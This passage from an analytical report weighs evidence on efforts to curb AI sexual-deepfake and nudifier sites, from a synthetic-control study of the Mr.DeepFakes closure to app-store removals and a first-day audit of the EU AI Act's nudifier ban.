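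To estimate what would have happened without the event, the researchers used synthetic control. For each deepfake section, a program weighted the site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity closely matched the deepfake section's before the event. Their combined activity after the event, with the same weights, served as the forecast. To judge whether a gap between the forecast and the actual activity could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for every other section as if that section had been affected. On site A, the deepfake section stood out most among the 27 sections, which would happen by chance with probability 1/27, or 0.037.

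| Section | Weekly posts above or below the forecast | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Site A also gained 111 more new contributors a week than forecast. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. The board's probability of 0.100 was the lowest possible with only ten boards to compare, though it looks weak.

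The researchers conclude that users moved to other sites, but the data firmly support only the narrower conclusion that activity on these three sites did not fall. The comparison sections hold ordinary pornography, so if AI tools were getting better and more popular in 2025, the AI sections would have outgrown them even without any closure. Activity in site B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections, which seem closest to what Mr.DeepFakes offered, did not rise significantly. On site A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, around a British deadline for websites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act. Site A's users may have been anticipating new laws, as the researchers suggest, or something else may have started the growth.

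The study counts people who post, but most visitors to a site such as Mr.DeepFakes only watch. Some of these viewers may have stopped watching when the site disappeared, but the counts could not show this.

#### Advertisements and app stores

Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025, but the advertising continued, and Indicator counted thousands of advertisements from that September onwards. The lawsuit may have reduced the number, but only a count made the same way before and after June could show whether it did. Banning an operator has not worked reliably either. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), Meta says that in 2025 it banned the operator behind the network of apps posing as pet portraits and workout coaches. Yet AI Forensics found the network still advertising on Meta's platforms in 2026.

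The app stores acted more visibly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project identified 55 nudifying apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads in total. The stores deleted most of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such apps in its March searches but none in June, and concludes that both stores had taken action.

The before-and-after comparison measured a change in search results, but a store can empty its results by blocking search terms as well as by deleting apps. The pet-portrait network was still in both stores in September. The removals probably made it harder for a casual customer to find a nudifier by searching for the obvious word, but anyone who came from an advertisement could still reach one.

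#### The first day of the EU ban

The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A system may stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or software that detects abuse. The highest fine is €35 million.

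On the same morning, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers were still open to visitors from Germany and Italy. Being reachable does not in itself break the law, so the audit also tested the safeguards. The testers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the woman without asking for payment, and six produced a nude for free. The sites' main safeguard was a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent.

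The test is strong evidence that the sites had not changed much by the first day. It is weaker evidence about how they treat pictures of real people, because the woman in the test did not exist, so there was no one whose consent was missing. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process uploads, or giving testers legal protection to use real photographs that volunteers donate.

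The audit also showed that the sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google. At least two sites sent the uploaded photo to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is right, Alibaba can't cut off those sites' access to the model, but whoever runs it for them could.

The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. That is almost four times the figure for Indicator's ten leading sites a year earlier, but the two lists may contain different sites, and choosing the ten biggest sites afresh each year favors those that have grown. To measure the ban's effect, researchers should follow every site on the October 2026 list, including any that close or move to a new domain.

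Visitors from outside the EU can then serve as the comparison group. Suppose that by March EU visits to the ten sites have fallen from 6.3 to 4.0 million a month, and visits from elsewhere from 31.7 to 30.0 million. The second figure gives the forecast for the EU without a ban:

6.3 × (30.0 / 31.7) = 6.0 million

The ban would then have cut EU visits by about 2 million, or a third. Some of that drop would not be real, because a European who hides their location with a virtual private network (VPN) moves from the first group to the second. Researchers would also have to check whether the missing visitors had gone to smaller nudifiers, phone apps or Telegram bots.

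Any effect of the ban will depend on enforcement by the member states. Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED, reports that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an enforcement authority. Only two of the ten sites are registered in the EU or connected to it, so national authorities may get further with the sites' suppliers. The Commission has started with suppliers, demanding information from Apple, Google and Meta on the day the ban took effect about how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).
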